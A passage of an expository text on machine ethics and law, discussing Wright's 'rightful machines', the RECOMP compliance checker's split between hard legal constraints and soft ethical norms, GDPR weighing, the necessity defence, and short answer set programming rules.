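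This is a plausible prediction, but it is an uncomfortable defence of leaving the matter to law. Each legislature made a rule about compensation without deciding whom the car should kill, and the manufacturer then worked out which death would cost it least. Someone who accepts Wright's view could reply that a legislature that dislikes the result can change the law.

Laws can also conflict by accident. If one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbids stopping outside a military base, the two conflict once somebody puts up a stop sign outside the base. Wright argues in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* that a logic of law should expose such conflicts rather than work around them, so that officials can resolve them. Answer set programming can do this if the solver reports that the two rules clash. Ranking the rules so that one silently overrides the other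 would hide the mistake from those officials.

Wright's position is close to RECOMP's, but she thinks law must itself meet a standard of justice, while RECOMP's checker enforces any legal rule entered into it, whether or not it is just. Following Kant, she regards a law as unjust if a whole people could not possibly consent to it, such as one that reserves high office for a hereditary class.

A machine that followed only duties of right would also leave many ethical obligations unmet. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* treats saving a drowning child, when this is easy, as an ethical obligation. Where the law imposes no duty to rescue, a robot could walk past the child and still be a rightful machine. Wright's later chapter, *Rightful Machines*, argues that moral machines must "first" be rightful, which allows ethical norms to come second. Her objection to coercion has little force against a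 program that merely prefers Plan 1 to Plan 4, because both plans are legal, the program has to pick one, and neither choice forces the user to live by anyone's ideals.

### Laws that require weighing

A hard constraint suits a legal rule with a definite answer, such as whether a buyer is under 18, but some GDPR rules require a program to weigh interests against each other. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six grounds for processing personal data. Another is a company's legitimate interests, unless the interests or rights of the person concerned override them. RECOMP's legal checker tests only for consent, so it would reject some plans that a lawyer would approve.

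A programmer could have a lawyer weigh the interests and enter the result as a fact, much as the nationality program took the minister's decision as an input. The norm is then a hard constraint again, but the lawyer has done the difficult part, the weighing, outside the program and may have to repeat it whenever the circumstances change.

The GDPR also requires companies to limit personal data to what their purpose needs. RECOMP treats data minimisation as one of its six soft ethical norms. The norm doesn't affect the published case, because every legal plan uses the same dataset. But suppose the user had authorised both datasets, and D2 included her marital status, which is irrelevant to her job search. If D1 then became unavailable, the ethical checker would choose the best plan that used D2, even though the company might be breaking the law. A norm can be both legal and ethical, so a designer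 who sorts norms by their source has to decide which checker should contain it.

Some legal systems even allow people to break a rule in order to avoid a greater harm. American criminal law has a "choice of evils" defence, which *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* mentions and which Kant would have rejected. A hiker caught in a blizzard, for instance, may break into an empty cabin to survive:

```
illegal(A) :- breaks_in(A), not necessary(A).
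necessary(A) :- avoids(A, E), causes(A, F), worse(E, F).
```

Somebody has to define `worse` for this program, just as somebody had to define `outweighs` for the program for Ross's duties. If the legal checker omitted this defence, it would remove the plan to enter the cabin before the ethical checker could compare it with freezing to death.

Lawmakers sometimes do the weighing in advance. In *Realtime Compliance Mechanism for AI (RECOMP)*, Paschke, Satoh and Ganascia (2024) describe a version for medical records in which staff can override their normal access rights in an emergency. PROLEG can easily express this as an ordinary exception, whereas the general defence of necessity is for emergencies that nobody foresaw.

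### Ethical norms that nothing outweighs

Soft constraints raise the opposite problem. Many people believe some acts, such as torture and slavery, are wrong whatever anyone gains from them. Copeland's rule cannot represent this belief because it counts each norm only as a vote, which the votes for other norms can outweigh.

The ranking also always selects something. Suppose process p2 never shows well-paid jobs to women and p1 breaks down. Plans 5 to 8 remain, and they all do equally badly on bias, so the checker chooses Plan 5 for its region and safety. (Such discrimination may well be illegal, but the legal checker contains only the GDPR.) Putting bias in the highest class would not help, since the four plans would still tie on it. A company that would rather send no recommendations at all needs an integrity constraint:

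```
:- chosen(P), uses(P, R), discriminates(R).
```

This turns an ethical norm into a hard one, and the software can enforce it without a new kind of logic. Kant also classes some ethical duties as strict, meaning they always apply, and others as wide, meaning they apply only sometimes.

A defender of soft ethical norms could point to the doctor who had to deceive or disclose. If both norms are hard, no plan is allowed. A job website can do nothing in that situation, but a moving car can't. The defender could also argue that nobody has the authority to declare an ethical norm absolute, and that one person's absolute prohibitions should not block everybody else's plans. This is a serious objection, but making every ethical norm soft is also a moral decision. It means that a faster server might outweigh a norm against discrimination, even though some people think discrimination is always wrong.

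RECOMP's division is still a practical starting point for a company. Managers may decide for themselves how to weigh efficiency against extra protection for users' data, but they may not transfer data illegally to make a service faster, and a regulator can fine them if they do.
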